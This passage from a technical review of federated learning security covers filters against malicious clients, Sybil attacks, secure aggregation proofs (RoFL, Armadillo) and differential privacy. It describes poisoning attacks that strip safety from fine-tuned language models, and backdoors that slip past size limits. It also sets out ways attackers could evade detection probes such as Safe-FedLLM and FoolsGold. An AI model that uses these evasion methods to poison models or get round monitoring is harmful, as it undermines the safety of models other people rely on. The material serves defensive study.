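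| Safe-FedLLM, shadow level | 77.1 | 51.3 | 96.9 | 96.0 |

The shadow-level version restored safety almost completely on both models. The other two did so on Llama in most cases, but on Qwen with LMSYS-Chat they did slightly worse than Multi-Krum. When the malicious clients used machine-written harmful answers instead, all three versions did much better than the older filters on both models.

Tao and colleagues also varied the share of malicious clients from 20% to 50% on Llama. With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, the shadow-level version kept the safe share between 75% and 77% throughout. With WildChat, the safe share fell to 42% when half the clients were malicious.

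Safe-FedLLM added five minutes to a training run of about two and a half hours, but its shadow matrices doubled the memory needed. The model's helpfulness was mostly unaffected. The main exception was the step-level version with WildChat, which scored 3.02 out of 10 for answer quality, against 3.95 for plain averaging under the same attack.

On Llama, the probe caught at least 97% of malicious updates at every share tested. It wrongly flagged 5% to 18% of honest updates in the step-level version, 2.5% to 17% in the client-level version, and under 1% in the shadow-level version. These error rates may be higher in practice, because the honest clients in each test drew on the same collection of chatbot conversations. An honest client such as a poison control centre, whose data are full of questions about lethal doses, would be harder to tell from a malicious one.

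The method works only if the server can read each client's update, and the step-level version also needs the intermediate results of local training. All clients must start from the same random LoRA values that the server used to train the probe, which Tao and colleagues admit may be hard to guarantee. A probe trained for one model may not work on another. The server also needs examples of the attack in advance. In these tests, the probe's training data came from other parts of the datasets that the clients used, so the results do not show whether it would detect a new kind of attack, such as a backdoor.

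Tao and colleagues did not test attackers who know about the probe, and the design seems to give them several ways around it. The shadow matrices never enter the shared model, so a malicious client could train them on harmless text while it poisons its real update. Against the other two versions, it could behave well for the first 20 rounds and attack in the remaining 80, when its weight no longer changes. It could also make the first layer of its update look normal and put the harmful changes in later layers. The shadow-level version, which has the best results, therefore depends most on malicious clients following instructions.

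### The cost to privacy

Most of these filters need each client's update in readable form. Cao and colleagues state that their server has full access to every update. Tao and colleagues' probe works without the clients' raw data, which they present as a privacy advantage, but a server can sometimes reconstruct text from updates. Clipping needs the least information, since the server only needs confirmation that each update is within the limit.

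The filters are also most likely to exclude people with unusual data. A low score itself reveals that a client's data differ from everyone else's. These clients give up as much privacy as the others, because the server must examine an update before rejecting it, but their data contribute little or nothing to the model.

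## Open membership and fake identities

Robust filters and secure aggregation both assume a limit on the share of dishonest clients. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) filters updates by similarity and assumes that at most half the clients are malicious. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) presents a secure aggregation protocol with settings chosen for at most 5% dishonest clients, and notes that earlier experiments mostly allowed up to 10%.

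An operator who vets hospitals has some reason to believe that the share of malicious clients will stay below such limits, but the operator of an open network does not, because one attacker can join as many times as it likes. With 100 honest clients, six fake ones are enough to exceed the 5% limit. Fifty fake clients make up a third of the total, which is more than Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol can tolerate if they collude with the server, and 100 make up half.

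*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave this problem its name. Douceur observed that some distributed systems give several machines the same task, so that one faulty machine cannot corrupt the result, while others divide a task among machines, so that no single one sees all the private data. Median aggregation relies on the first method, and the secret shares in secure aggregation rely on the second. Both fail if one person controls the supposedly separate participants.

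### Outvoting honest clients

If 100 honest clients send 1 and 100 fake clients send −1, neither group is a majority, so a majority-based filter has no basis for choosing between them. Adding one more fake client makes the median −1.

An attacker may need only a few fake clients if few honest clients have data on the target. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, trained a small model to recognise handwritten digits with ten honest clients, each with images of only one digit. The fake clients trained on images of 1s labelled as 7s. With plain averaging, one fake client made the model mistake 35.9% of 1s for 7s, and two raised this to 96.2%. The two fake clients were only a sixth of all clients, but they outnumbered the one honest client that had any 1s. In a language model, an attacker who targets a rare language or disease may also have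 to outweigh only a few honest clients.

Random selection gives the attacker further chances. If 20% of a large population is malicious and each round has ten clients, the probability that at least five of them are malicious is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.2^k\,0.8^{10-k}\approx 0.033$$

This is about one round in 30. Over 100 rounds, the probability that it happens at least once is $1-(1-0.033)^{100}$, or about 96%.

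With 100 clients per round, the probability that at least half are malicious falls below one in a billion. Larger rounds solve the problem if the malicious share is fixed, but an attacker can increase that share by creating fake identities. An attacker with 250 identities among 1,000 honest clients makes up 20% of the population. Adding 750 more identities raises that share to 50%, which gives the attacker at least an even chance of controlling half or more of the clients in a round of any size.

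### Isolating one client in secure aggregation

Fake identities also let an attacker get around the masks that hide updates. In a secure aggregation group of 100, someone who controls 99 members and learns the total can subtract those members' updates to recover the remaining client's update.

The server is in the best position to add fake clients because it usually chooses who takes part. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) tested an attack in which the server picks a target and fills the rest of the round with its own clients. These clients all send zeros, so the total is the target's update. The server also sends out a model altered to make the training examples easier to separate.

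A low share of fake clients does not protect the target if the server can choose them all for one round. Ninety-nine fake clients would be about 0.01% of a population of a million. Random selection that the server cannot influence would help. A random group of 100 would almost never contain exactly one honest client if half the population were fake, but about 37% of groups would if 99% were fake.

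Boenisch and colleagues also had each client add a little noise to its update before secure aggregation. This protects clients only if their combined noise is large enough. In a round of 100 clients, one client's noise has only about a tenth of the standard deviation intended for the total, and the fake clients add none. The scheme could still protect a client against Pasquini and colleagues' attack with inconsistent models, because the other clients in that attack are honest and add their shares of the noise.

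In one test, each round had 50 clients with 20 images each. The table shows how many of the target's images the server could extract individually, though with some noise.

| Honest clients in the round, including the target | Target's images extracted |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% |
| 5 | 63.3% |
| 10 | 40.0% |
| 20 | 25.0% |
| 30 | 13.3% |
| 40 | 0% |

The paper's main text gives 95% for the first case. Either way, the server does not need to isolate the target completely. The attack also recovered film reviews from a text classifier, but did poorly on reviews the model already classified well, because their gradients were very small. The models were small, so the extraction rates may not apply to large language models, but the subtraction works for any model.

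Boenisch and colleagues consider the attack practical for a company that runs federated training. They cite an earlier experiment in which Google researchers added 189 of their own devices to Gboard's training.

Cryptographic checks on the fake clients do not solve the problem. Even if those clients proved that they had computed genuine gradients on real data, the server would still know those gradients and could subtract them.

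Gilbert argues that clients would therefore need a trusted third party to confirm that other clients are real. He considers this harder than certifying websites, since a fake client can behave exactly like a real one. He concludes that secure aggregation is unnecessary because clients have to trust someone anyway. This conclusion goes too far, because secure aggregation still protects clients from an intruder who can read everything on the server but cannot enrol clients or choose who takes part.

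### Making identities expensive

Douceur proved that fake identities are always possible without a central authority, except under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources and coordination. A common defense requires each identity to demonstrate a resource that a single machine could not easily provide for many identities at once.

In a proof of work, for example, the server sends each client a random number $y$, and the client must find $x$ and $z$ such that

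$$\mathrm{hash}(x\,|\,y\,|\,z)\ \text{ends in } n \text{ zero bits}$$

The bars mean that the client joins the three values. The client can find a solution only by trial and error, and each additional zero bit doubles the expected work. The server can check the answer with one calculation.

Douceur showed two limits of such tests. An attacker with $\rho$ times the resources of the weakest honest client can pass as $\rho$ clients, so a data centre with the computing power of 1,000 phones can pose as 1,000 phones. The server must also test everyone at the same time. If a puzzle takes one minute to solve and newcomers can join at any time, one machine can create 1,440 identities in a day.

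A federated server could solve the timing problem by repeating the test at the start of every round. But honest users' phones would then drain their batteries on puzzles, and data centres would still have more computing power than phones. The test also doesn't protect against a dishonest server, which can exempt its own clients. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, an older review that categorises 90 papers, reports that there is no general solution and that resource tests are the most common proposal.

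If clients contribute only computing power, the training itself can serve as the test, so the work need not be wasted. Updates were scored this way for Covenant-72B, a language model trained by an open network.

To limit fake identities, a network can require a key built into each device. An attacker then has to buy a separate device for each fake identity, but 99 phones cost only $2,475 at the price of $25 per phone that Shejwalkar and colleagues used. Everyone has to trust the manufacturer to issue only one key per device. A permanent key also reduces privacy because it links everything the device sends.

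If a network requires a $100 deposit for each identity, an attacker with 100 identities must tie up $10,000. The attacker loses the money only if someone can show that it cheated, for example by repeating the calculation on public data. When the data is private, others can only suspect cheating, and a rule that confiscates deposits for unusual updates would punish honest clients with unusual data. Deposits also exclude people who cannot afford them, and the payments may reveal who the participants are.

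Fung and colleagues mention proof of stake, which weights clients by how much value they have staked, so splitting $1,000 among 100 accounts brings no extra influence. But it also gives the richest participants the most influence over the model, even if a small clinic has the data that would improve it most.

### Vetting, vouching and reputation

An identity check, such as a passport or a contract with a hospital, limits fake participants more directly. But it ends open participation and creates a record of who took part, which is sensitive if the model is for people with a particular illness. Fung and colleagues assume that attackers can get past such checks by creating false accounts or taking over honest ones. If the server does the vetting, it can also approve its own fake clients.

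Existing members could vouch for new ones instead, but Douceur showed that this can make the problem worse. If a newcomer needs three members to vouch for it, three colluding members can admit any number of fake clients.

Reputation systems give more weight to clients that have behaved well. Biscotti, which Boenisch and colleagues review, uses a blockchain to choose participants without a central server. It treats a client as honest if its updates are similar to those of many other clients. Boenisch and colleagues point out that an attacker could earn a good reputation with normal updates and then neglect another duty, such as adding noise to protect other people's data. Similarity is also a poor sign of honesty if most of the other clients are fake.

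Attackers can escape a bad reputation by rejoining under a new name, so newcomers have to start with little influence. Honest newcomers must therefore also wait to gain influence, and a phone that takes part only once never builds a reputation.

### FoolsGold

Fung and colleagues' own defence, FoolsGold, looks for clients that behave too much alike. It assumes that an attacker's fake clients push the model in the same direction, while honest clients differ because their data do. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds and calculates the cosine of the angle between every two totals:

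$$H_i=\sum_t\Delta_{i,t},\qquad c_{ij}=\frac{\langle H_i,H_j\rangle}{\lVert H_i\rVert\,\lVert H_j\rVert}$$

FoolsGold sets a client's weight to 1 minus its highest similarity to any other client, with some adjustments to protect honest clients. Suppose two fakes have totals of (0, 2) and (0, 5), and an honest client has (3, 4). The fakes' similarity to each other is 1, so their weights are 0. The honest client's similarity to each fake is 0.8. Because the fakes have a higher maximum similarity, FoolsGold multiplies the honest client's similarity by 0.8/1 to get 0.64, which gives it a weight of 0.36. FoolsGold then rescales the weights so that the highest is 1 and pushes values near the extremes to 0 or 1, which leaves the honest client with a weight of 1.

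The adjustments don't always work. If another honest client had a total of (4, −3), its weight would already be 1, so rescaling would leave the first honest client's weight at 0.36. The final step would then reduce it to 0.

FoolsGold does not need an honest majority. In a test on handwritten digit recognition, it blocked an attack by 990 fake clients against ten honest ones and kept accuracy high. More fakes make the method more effective because they provide more similar pairs to detect. But it does badly against a single attacker, because there are no other attackers to compare it with, so Fung and colleagues suggest combining it with Multi-Krum.

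An attacker who knows how FoolsGold works can also disguise the similarity between fakes. Two fakes can send $a+\zeta$ and $a-\zeta$, where $a$ is the poisoned update and $\zeta$ is random noise. The noise makes the updates look different but cancels in the sum. This worked when FoolsGold compared all the parameters, but failed when it compared only the most important tenth or so. Fakes can also hold back poisoned updates whenever their past contributions are too similar. In one setting, this required at least ten fakes for each honest client with opposing data, compared with slightly more than one against plain averaging, but needing more fakes is a weak deterrent if accounts are free.

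An attacker who can observe an honest client's updates could use FoolsGold to exclude that client. If a fake client copied those updates, as in Karimireddy and colleagues' mimic attack, FoolsGold would give both clients a weight of 0.

Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on image, network-traffic and product-review classifiers. For the larger neural networks, they compared only the gradients of the output layer, which ordinary LoRA clients do not send, so it is unclear how well FoolsGold would work for current language models. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) introduces SybilWall, which extends FoolsGold's approach to networks without a central server, partly because a single server struggles with many clients.

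### Linked histories and anonymous credentials

FoolsGold requires the server to read each update and to know which updates came from the same client. The history makes fakes easier to detect because random differences between rounds partly cancel. Suppose each of two fakes sends a common vector $b$ plus independent noise of average squared length $s^2$ in every round. After $T$ rounds, the similarity of their totals is roughly

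$$\frac{\lVert b\rVert^2}{\lVert b\rVert^2+s^2/T}$$

If $s^2$ is nine times $\lVert b\rVert^2$, the similarity is 0.1 after one round and 0.9 after 81 rounds. Fung and colleagues saw this benefit in a test with very noisy updates, where using the history of updates stopped attacks that otherwise succeeded.

A curious server can use the same history to learn more about an honest client. One update might reveal the name of a town, another an occupation and a third an illness. Together, these details may identify a person, even if the server knows the client only by a pseudonym.

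Anonymous credentials can prevent this linking while still limiting each client to one submission per round. An issuer checks a person once and signs a secret key $k$ without seeing it. In round $r$, the client submits a tag

$$\tau_r=F_k(r)$$

where $F$ is a function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The client adds a zero-knowledge proof that it calculated the tag from a key with a valid signature. If it submits twice in round 12, both submissions have the same tag and the server rejects one. Its tag in round 13 looks unrelated.

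The issuer must still give each person only one credential, so this method keeps the identity check but separates it from the training. If the server is also the issuer, it can give itself 99 credentials and isolate a client as before. Without linked histories, the server cannot use FoolsGold's totals or build up reputations.

Even with anonymous credentials, a server that reads the updates might be able to tell which ones came from the same client. FoolsGold works because clients' data give their updates distinctive directions, and a server could use those directions to recognise a client across rounds. The credentials therefore protect anonymity better if secure aggregation also hides the individual updates, but the server then cannot compare them.

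A compromise is to keep the same tag for a limited period, such as 20 rounds. In the example above, the fakes' similarity would reach about 0.69 in that time. The server could link at most 20 of an honest client's updates by their tags, but an attacker would get a clean record every 20 rounds.

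## Checking updates that the server cannot read

Secure aggregation stops the server from inspecting individual updates, but a client can still prove that its hidden update meets a condition, usually a size limit. The server can also combine the updates in small groups and filter the group totals, or have the clients jointly compute a filter on encrypted pieces of the updates. These methods restore some of the server's ability to check updates, but they either need much more computation or reveal more about the clients.

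### Commitments and proofs of size

A client begins by publishing a commitment to its update. This hides the update but prevents the client from changing it later. The usual commitment to a number $w$ is

$$c=g^{w}h^{r}$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public members of a mathematical group and $r$ is a secret random number.

Suppose the clients calculate modulo 23, with $g=2$ and $h=3$. Client 1 commits to 3 with $r=2$. It calculates $2^3\times3^2=72$ and publishes the remainder, 3. Client 2 commits to 4 with $r=1$, calculates 48 and publishes 2. The product of the two commitments is 6, which is also the commitment to the sum, 7, with $r=3$. The server can therefore add committed values without opening them. Client 1's commitment could hide any number from 0 to 10, each with a different $r$. To cheat, the client would have to find another pair $(w,r)$ that gives the same commitment. This is easy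 with such small numbers but infeasible in the groups real protocols use.

The client then gives a zero-knowledge proof that its update is within the limit. One way to prove that an update $x$ has length at most $B$ relies on the fact that every non-negative whole number is a sum of four squares. The client finds whole numbers that satisfy

$$B^2=\lVert x\rVert^2+a_1^2+a_2^2+a_3^2+a_4^2$$

commits to them and proves that the equation holds. For the update (3, 4) and a limit of 6, the difference is $36-25=11$, which equals $3^2+1^2+1^2+0^2$. An update of length 7 leaves $-13$, which is not a sum of squares.

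The proof must also prevent a client from using modular arithmetic to make a large update look small. Modulo 101, the update (10, 1) has a squared length of $100+1$, which wraps around to zero. The client therefore proves that its numbers are too small for the sum of their squares to wrap around.

An update contains thousands or millions of numbers, so checking a separate equation for each one would take too long. Instead, the client multiplies each equation by a random factor, adds the results, and proves only the sum. If any of the equations is false, the sum is almost certainly false too. The client derives the random factors by hashing its commitments, so it cannot choose its numbers to suit the factors.

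### RoFL

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, added such proofs to secure aggregation. A round has four steps:

1. Each client commits to every number in its update, using its secure aggregation mask as the random $r$. It also publishes $g^r$.
2. It proves that its update is within the limit. The limit can apply to each number separately or to the length of the whole update.
3. The server checks the proofs and discards any update that fails.
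4. The clients help the server recover the sum of the masks. The server multiplies the commitments, removes the masks and is left with $g$ raised to the sum of the updates. It can find this exponent by searching, because the sum is small.

The extra value $g^r$ lets the server detect a malicious client that commits to a small update but gives the wrong mask during unmasking, which could change the total by any amount. The server checks the recovered sum of the masks against the product of the $g^r$ values. If they disagree, it abandons the round and tries again with other clients. This protects the model, but an attacker can still waste rounds.

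The limit has to suit the honest clients. Lycklama and colleagues have each client report the length of its update and set the limit at 1.5 times the median. If five clients report 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 20, the limit is 1.5. The clients do not need to prove that their reports are true, since a minority of false reports cannot move the median far. The server learns roughly how large each client's update is, which Lycklama and colleagues consider a marginal loss of privacy.

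Checking the proofs takes most of the server's time. For an update of 262,000 numbers, the server took 19 to 20 seconds per client on a machine with 16 virtual processors. The client took about two and a half minutes to create its proof on the same type of machine, and about eight minutes on a weaker one. When the limit applied to the update's length, the client sent 75 megabytes, 72 times as much as without protection.

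Computing time and upload size grow in proportion to the length of the update. A LoRA adapter with 20 million parameters, slightly more than Zhang and colleagues trained, is about 76 times as long. By linear extrapolation, the server would need about 25 minutes per client, or 42 hours for a round of 100 clients on one such machine. Each client would need more than three hours for its proof and would upload 5.7 gigabytes. The server could divide the checking among many machines, but each client would still have to do its own share of the work. The largest model tested had 818,000 parameters, and Lycklama and colleagues extrapolated some of the figures even for that model.

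A faster method checks only a random sample of the numbers in each update, which the server chooses after the clients have committed to their updates. This reduced the server's time from 19 to 3 seconds per client and the client's from 154 to 9 seconds. If at least 0.5% of the numbers in a malicious update exceed the limit, a sample of about 3,700 misses them all with a probability of one in 100 million. The sample hardly needs to grow with the model. But if an attacker exceeds the limit in only 0.01% of the numbers, the same sample misses them about 70% of the time. The method also cannot enforce a limit on the update's length, because one unchecked number could make the sum of squares wrap around.

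The server can save more time by checking the proofs while the clients train for the next round, which made training one image model 39% faster. It must finish checking before it unmasks the next total. Otherwise, a malicious client could replace the shared model with one designed to extract the other clients' data, and the server would receive the results.

### Removing cheats without restarting the round

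Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo so that malicious clients cannot force a restart. Each client encrypts its update with a short secret key $s_i$:

$$y_i=As_i+e_i+\Delta x_i \pmod q$$

where $A$ is a public matrix, $e_i$ is a little random noise and $\Delta$ is a large constant. The sum of the encrypted updates decrypts with the sum of the keys, so the clients only need to add up the keys secretly. A key has 256 numbers, however long the update is.

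For example, let $A=7$ and $\Delta=100$. Client 1 has update 4, key 3 and noise 1, so it sends $21+1+400=422$. Client 2 has update 7, key 5 and noise 2, so it sends $35+2+700=737$. The messages add up to 1,159. The keys add up to 8, so the server subtracts $7\times8=56$ and gets 1,103. It rounds this to 1,100 and divides by 100 to get the correct total, 11.

A randomly chosen committee of clients adds up the keys. Each client splits its key into secret shares, sends one to each committee member, and proves to the server that the shares are correct and the update is within the limit. A malicious client might still send one member a share that does not match its proof. If one member added this client's share and another left it out, their totals would cover different sets of clients and the server could not combine them.

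A member who receives a bad share complains to the server. The complaint includes evidence, because otherwise a malicious member could get honest clients removed. The server then tells the whole committee which clients to leave out. It can also correct a limited number of false totals from malicious members.

The committee can tolerate only a limited share of malicious members. If $\eta$ is that share, $\delta$ is the share who drop out and $\lambda$ is the length of the key, the number of members $C$ must satisfy

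$$C>\frac{\lambda-1}{1-\delta-3\eta}$$

With 5% malicious clients and 5% dropouts, the committee needs at least 319 members. Ma and colleagues use 512 in case the random selection picks more malicious clients than expected. The minimum rises to 729 with 20% malicious clients and 5,101 with 30%. At about 32%, no committee is large enough. An attacker who can create fake identities could push the malicious share past this limit, so systems using Armadillo still need to control membership.

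### Rounds and costs compared

Ma and colleagues compare Armadillo with RoFL and two other systems, EIFFeL (2022) and ACORN (2023). In EIFFeL, each client divides its whole update into secret shares for all the other clients, who jointly check it. They can check almost any condition, but the work for each client grows with the square of the number of clients. ACORN uses the same kind of size proofs as Armadillo and has two versions. ACORN-detect stops the round when it detects cheating, while ACORN-robust identifies the malicious clients and removes their updates.

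In the table, $\ell$ is the length of the update and $n$ is the number of clients. The third column shows how a client's computation grows, without constant factors.

| System | Message rounds | Client's computation | If a client cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | 4 | $\ell n^2$ | Unclear |
| RoFL | 6 | $\ell\log n$ | The round may fail |
| ACORN-detect | 7 | $\ell\log n$ | The round fails |
| ACORN-robust | 9–13 for 1,000 clients | $\ell\log n+\log^2 n$ | The server removes the cheat |
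| Armadillo | 3 | $\ell+C$, or $n+C$ for the committee's work | The server removes the cheat |

The entry for EIFFeL is unclear because the Armadillo paper contradicts itself. The paper lists EIFFeL in its comparison table as able to finish despite cheating, but says in its discussion of related work that an honest server using EIFFeL does not always get the correct sum.

The number of message rounds matters because the server must wait for slow clients in each one. If a protocol can lose 10% of its clients in total, it can lose 3.3% per round over three rounds but only 1.1% over nine, so with nine rounds the server must wait longer in each. In simulations with 1,000 clients, Armadillo took 37 to 55 seconds and ACORN-robust at least 203 to 341 seconds. ACORN's developers had not implemented the robust version, so Ma and colleagues estimated its computing time by counting operations.

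The measurements for Armadillo cover updates of up to about 16,000 numbers. At that length, a client needed about 15 seconds on a single thread of an Apple M4 processor and sent 660 kilobytes. The server can check many clients' proofs together, so each additional client added about 15 milliseconds to its work.

The same linear extrapolation to 20 million parameters gives about 19 seconds of server time per client for Armadillo, compared with 25 minutes for RoFL. This comparison is rough because the hardware differed. The client's proof would still take about five hours on one thread, and the upload would be about 640 megabytes. These estimates assume that the encryption works equally well for updates more than 1,000 times longer than those tested, although Ma and colleagues chose its settings for short ones. They consider large language models outside Armadillo's scope.

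Their settings also require clients to round each number in the update to a whole number from −6 to 6. This keeps the total for 5,000 clients small enough to avoid wraparound. Nobody has shown that fine-tuning a language model works well with such coarse updates.

### Trust in the server

Armadillo protects privacy only if the server follows the protocol, partly because of how its complaint system works. A committee member who complains about a share reveals that share as evidence. A dishonest server could forward an honest client's share with the wrong commitment, so that the member complains and exposes the share. With enough of these shares, the server could rebuild the client's key and read the client's update.

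A malicious client working with an honest-but-curious server could try something similar by copying an honest client's encrypted shares and submitting them as its own. Armadillo prevents this by tying each encrypted share to its sender, so a copied share is invalid and the complaint reveals nothing. A dishonest server could exploit a related weakness in ACORN-robust, which removes a cheating client by recovering the masks on its update. The server could falsely accuse an honest client and unmask that client's update.

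Lycklama and colleagues claim that RoFL protects privacy even from a dishonest server. Ma and colleagues object that nobody has formally proved this for RoFL or ACORN-detect, and that the usual proof cannot work. That proof has to show that someone who knows only the sum could have produced all the messages the server receives. When the server is dishonest, the proof relies on changing the output of a hash function after the clients have sent their messages. But clients who have to prove that they used the hash function correctly must commit to its output, which then cannot be changed. The objection is not an attack on RoFL, and a different proof or protocol might still succeed.

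Armadillo also needs a defence against a server that sends different models to different clients because, unlike Flamingo, it has no shared masks to tie to the model. Ma and colleagues suggest that each client send the committee a hash of the model it received, and that the committee exclude any client whose hash differs from the majority's.

### What a size limit misses

A small update can still carry a backdoor. Lycklama and colleagues tested a limit on update size, set at 1.5 times the median, on two image classifiers with one malicious client among the 30 or 40 in each round. The limit stopped attacks on common inputs. Backdoors meant to make the model classify 7s as 1s or green cars as birds worked less than 10% of the time.

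Attacks on rare inputs succeeded gradually. The attacker tried to make one model classify European-style 7s as 1s and the other classify Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The digit backdoor worked half the time after 75 rounds, and the plane backdoor did so after 500. Training on mislabelled images alone also worked, so a proof of correct training would not have stopped the attack.

An attacker can also turn common inputs into rare ones by adding an artificial pattern to them. This raised the backdoor's success by more than 85% for the digits and 25% for the photographs.

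The limit also becomes less effective as the attacker controls more clients. On the digits, the attack on common inputs almost always failed when up to 6.6% of the clients in each round were malicious, but succeeded more than half the time at 26.7%. Lycklama et al. and Shejwalkar et al. consider such a large share unlikely in practice, but an attacker can reach it more easily in an open network by creating fake identities.

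LoRA complicates the choice of limit, because the effect of an update depends on the current matrices. Suppose the matrices $A$ and $B$ are single numbers and an update adds 0.5 to both. If $A=B=1$, their product rises from 1 to 2.25. If $A=B=3$, it rises from 9 to 12.25, a change 2.6 times as large. A limit on the changes to $A$ and $B$ therefore does not directly limit the change to the model.

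Clients could prove more complicated conditions, but the proofs would take longer to produce. For an update of 8,192 numbers, a client took 5.5 seconds to produce a specialised size proof. With the same kind of commitment, a general-purpose proof system called Groth16 took about ten minutes, although the server could check the result faster. It is also unclear which condition would rule out a backdoor, because the server's operator does not know the trigger.

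### Adding up small groups

The server can use a robust rule without seeing individual updates if it divides the clients into random groups. Each group uses secure aggregation to reveal only its total, and the server applies a rule such as the median to the group averages. This adds secure aggregation to the bucketing method of Karimireddy and colleagues. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) propose a similar design and point out that it can be combined with secure aggregation. They assume that the server doesn't collude with any clients.

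Larger groups hide each client better, but they also help the attacker, because one malicious client can spoil a whole group's average. Suppose there are $n$ clients, $f$ of them malicious, in groups of $b$. There are $n/b$ groups, and in the worst case each malicious client is in a different one. The median needs a majority of unspoiled groups:

$$f<\frac{n}{2b}\qquad\text{or}\qquad fb<\frac{n}{2}$$

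If ten of 100 clients are attackers, groups of four are safe because at most ten of the 25 groups can contain an attacker, which leaves at least 15 good ones. Groups of five can fail because half of the 20 groups may contain an attacker. If the server assigns clients at random, this happens in about one round in ten. With groups of ten, about two thirds of the groups would contain an attacker in a typical round.

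The largest safe group depends only on the share of malicious clients:

| Malicious clients | Largest group that is always safe |
|---|---|
| 1% | 49 |
| 5% | 9 |
| 10% | 4 |
| 20% | 2 |

If 25% of participants are malicious, even groups of two are unsafe, so the server would have to see every update separately. The limits are slightly looser when a very large population is split into groups at random, because some attackers will share a group. Groups of six would then usually be safe if 10% of participants were malicious.

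Zhu and colleagues derive a similar group size theoretically. They use slightly more than twice as many groups as there are malicious clients. For 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and a 1% chance of failure, their formula gives 24 groups of about four clients each.

A group of four gives weak privacy. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered 78% of sentences exactly from the average gradient of four clients, although only under particular conditions. Privacy is weaker still if malicious clients share their updates with the server. If three of them are grouped with an honest client, the server could subtract their updates to isolate the honest one. With ten attackers among 100 clients, the chance of this happening to a given honest client is about one in 1,300 per round, or about 7% over 100 rounds.

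Changing the groups each round creates another leak if the clients' updates stay similar. Suppose three clients always send 3, 8 and 4, and over several rounds the server sees the total for each pair: 11, 7 and 12. The server can recover the first client's update by adding the two totals that include it, subtracting the third and halving the result, which gives $(11+7-12)/2=3$. Real updates change between rounds, so the server would get only an estimate. Ma and colleagues cite research showing that a server can learn about clients from sums over many rounds unless it chooses the groups carefully.

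Zhu and colleagues also replace the median with rules whose error grows more slowly with the number of parameters. One, called filtering, looks for a direction in which the updates vary too much, reduces the influence of the most extreme updates, and repeats. Filtering takes so much computation that they split the model into blocks of 1,000 parameters and filter each block separately.

They tested the rules on two sets of small images, with 20 malicious clients out of 100. Filtering individual updates worked well against every attack they tried, but filtering group averages did worse. They suspect that the grouped version tolerates fewer malicious clients. When 20% of clients are malicious, even the median is guaranteed to work only with groups of one or two, which provide almost no privacy.

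### Computing a filter on secret shares

Clients can avoid revealing group totals by splitting their updates into secret shares and having the shareholders compute the filter. Krum, for example, needs the squared distance between each pair of updates. Suppose client 1 has the update 4 and encodes it in the line $4+2x$, while client 2 has 7 and uses the line $7+x$. Three shareholders receive the values of both lines at $x=1$, 2 and 3 respectively.

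| Shareholder | Share of 4 | Share of 7 | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The last column has three points on the curve $(3-x)^2$, whose value at $x=0$ is 9. This is the correct squared distance between 4 and 7, and no single shareholder saw either update. Multiplying shares turns a line into a quadratic, so recovering the result takes three honest shareholders instead of two. Real protocols add fresh randomness before they reveal a result, because the full curve contains more information than the distance.

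Even the distances between updates reveal private information. They show which clients have similar data and whose data are unusual. An attacker with two fake clients can also use them to learn a chosen number in another client's update. Suppose an honest client has the update (3, 5), and the fake clients send (0, 0) and (1, 0). The squared distances are 34 and 29. With these fake updates, the difference is always twice the first number minus 1, so the attacker learns that the first number is 3. The attacker can test for a particular text in a similar way, by choosing fake updates that differ in the direction that text would produce.

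The parties holding the secret shares could keep the distances between updates hidden and reveal only the result, but Krum's result is one client's entire update. Anyone who receives the new model could try to reconstruct that client's data from it. Multi-Krum is safer because it averages several updates. The median is computed separately for each parameter, so its values usually come from different clients. This makes an attack harder but still reveals some individual values.

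Computation is a further obstacle for language models. With 100 clients and 20 million parameters, Krum compares 4,950 pairs of updates, which takes about 99 billion multiplications for each shareholder. At four bytes per number, each shareholder would also receive 8 gigabytes of shares per round, though packing several numbers into one share would reduce this. The median requires at least 2 billion comparisons, which are especially slow because shareholders cannot tell from their own shares which of two numbers is larger and must exchange messages to find out.

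FLTrust suits this approach better because it compares each update with one public reference instead of with every other update. Shareholders can do most of that calculation on their own shares. They need to multiply shares together only to find the length of each update, which takes about 2 billion multiplications for 100 clients. But if the server sees the angle between each update and the reference, it can choose a reference that tests for a particular fact about a client.

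Lycklama and colleagues consider general methods of this kind too demanding for ordinary federated clients, so they use size limits instead. Ma and colleagues argue that no client should have to process every other client's full update. They mention a theoretical protocol that could compute any function with little work for each client, but it relies on fully homomorphic encryption, which allows arbitrary calculations on encrypted data. It is unclear whether this protocol would be practical. Separate servers could do most of the computation instead, if the clients trust them not to collude.

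### Proving that the server filtered honestly

A dishonest server could skip the filter or claim that an honest client failed it. In the protocol that Lesaignoux and colleagues published in 2026, the server must prove that it filtered the updates correctly. Clients no longer have to trust the server to filter correctly, but the server can read their updates.

This is useful for hospitals that are willing to let a server see their updates but want evidence that it treats everyone equally. It would help less in an open network, where a server could create more fake clients than there are honest ones. The fake clients' updates could then look typical, and the server could prove that it had applied the filter correctly even though the filter had rejected the honest clients.

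## Differential privacy and resistance to malicious clients

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from an update or a finished model, whatever attack they use. It requires random noise, which interferes much more with robust filters if the clients add it before filtering than if the server adds it afterwards.

### Noise from the clients or from the server

Both approaches start with clipping, because the noise must be large enough to hide the largest contribution anyone could make. Clients that don't trust the server add the noise themselves. Each one clips the gradient of every record to a length of at most $C$, averages the results over a batch of $b$ records, and adds Gaussian noise to every number in the average. For one training step and $\varepsilon<1$, a standard deviation of

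$$s=\frac{2C\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{b\,\varepsilon}$$

gives each record $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy. The server sees only the noisy result, so the guarantee holds even if the server is dishonest and every other client is fake.

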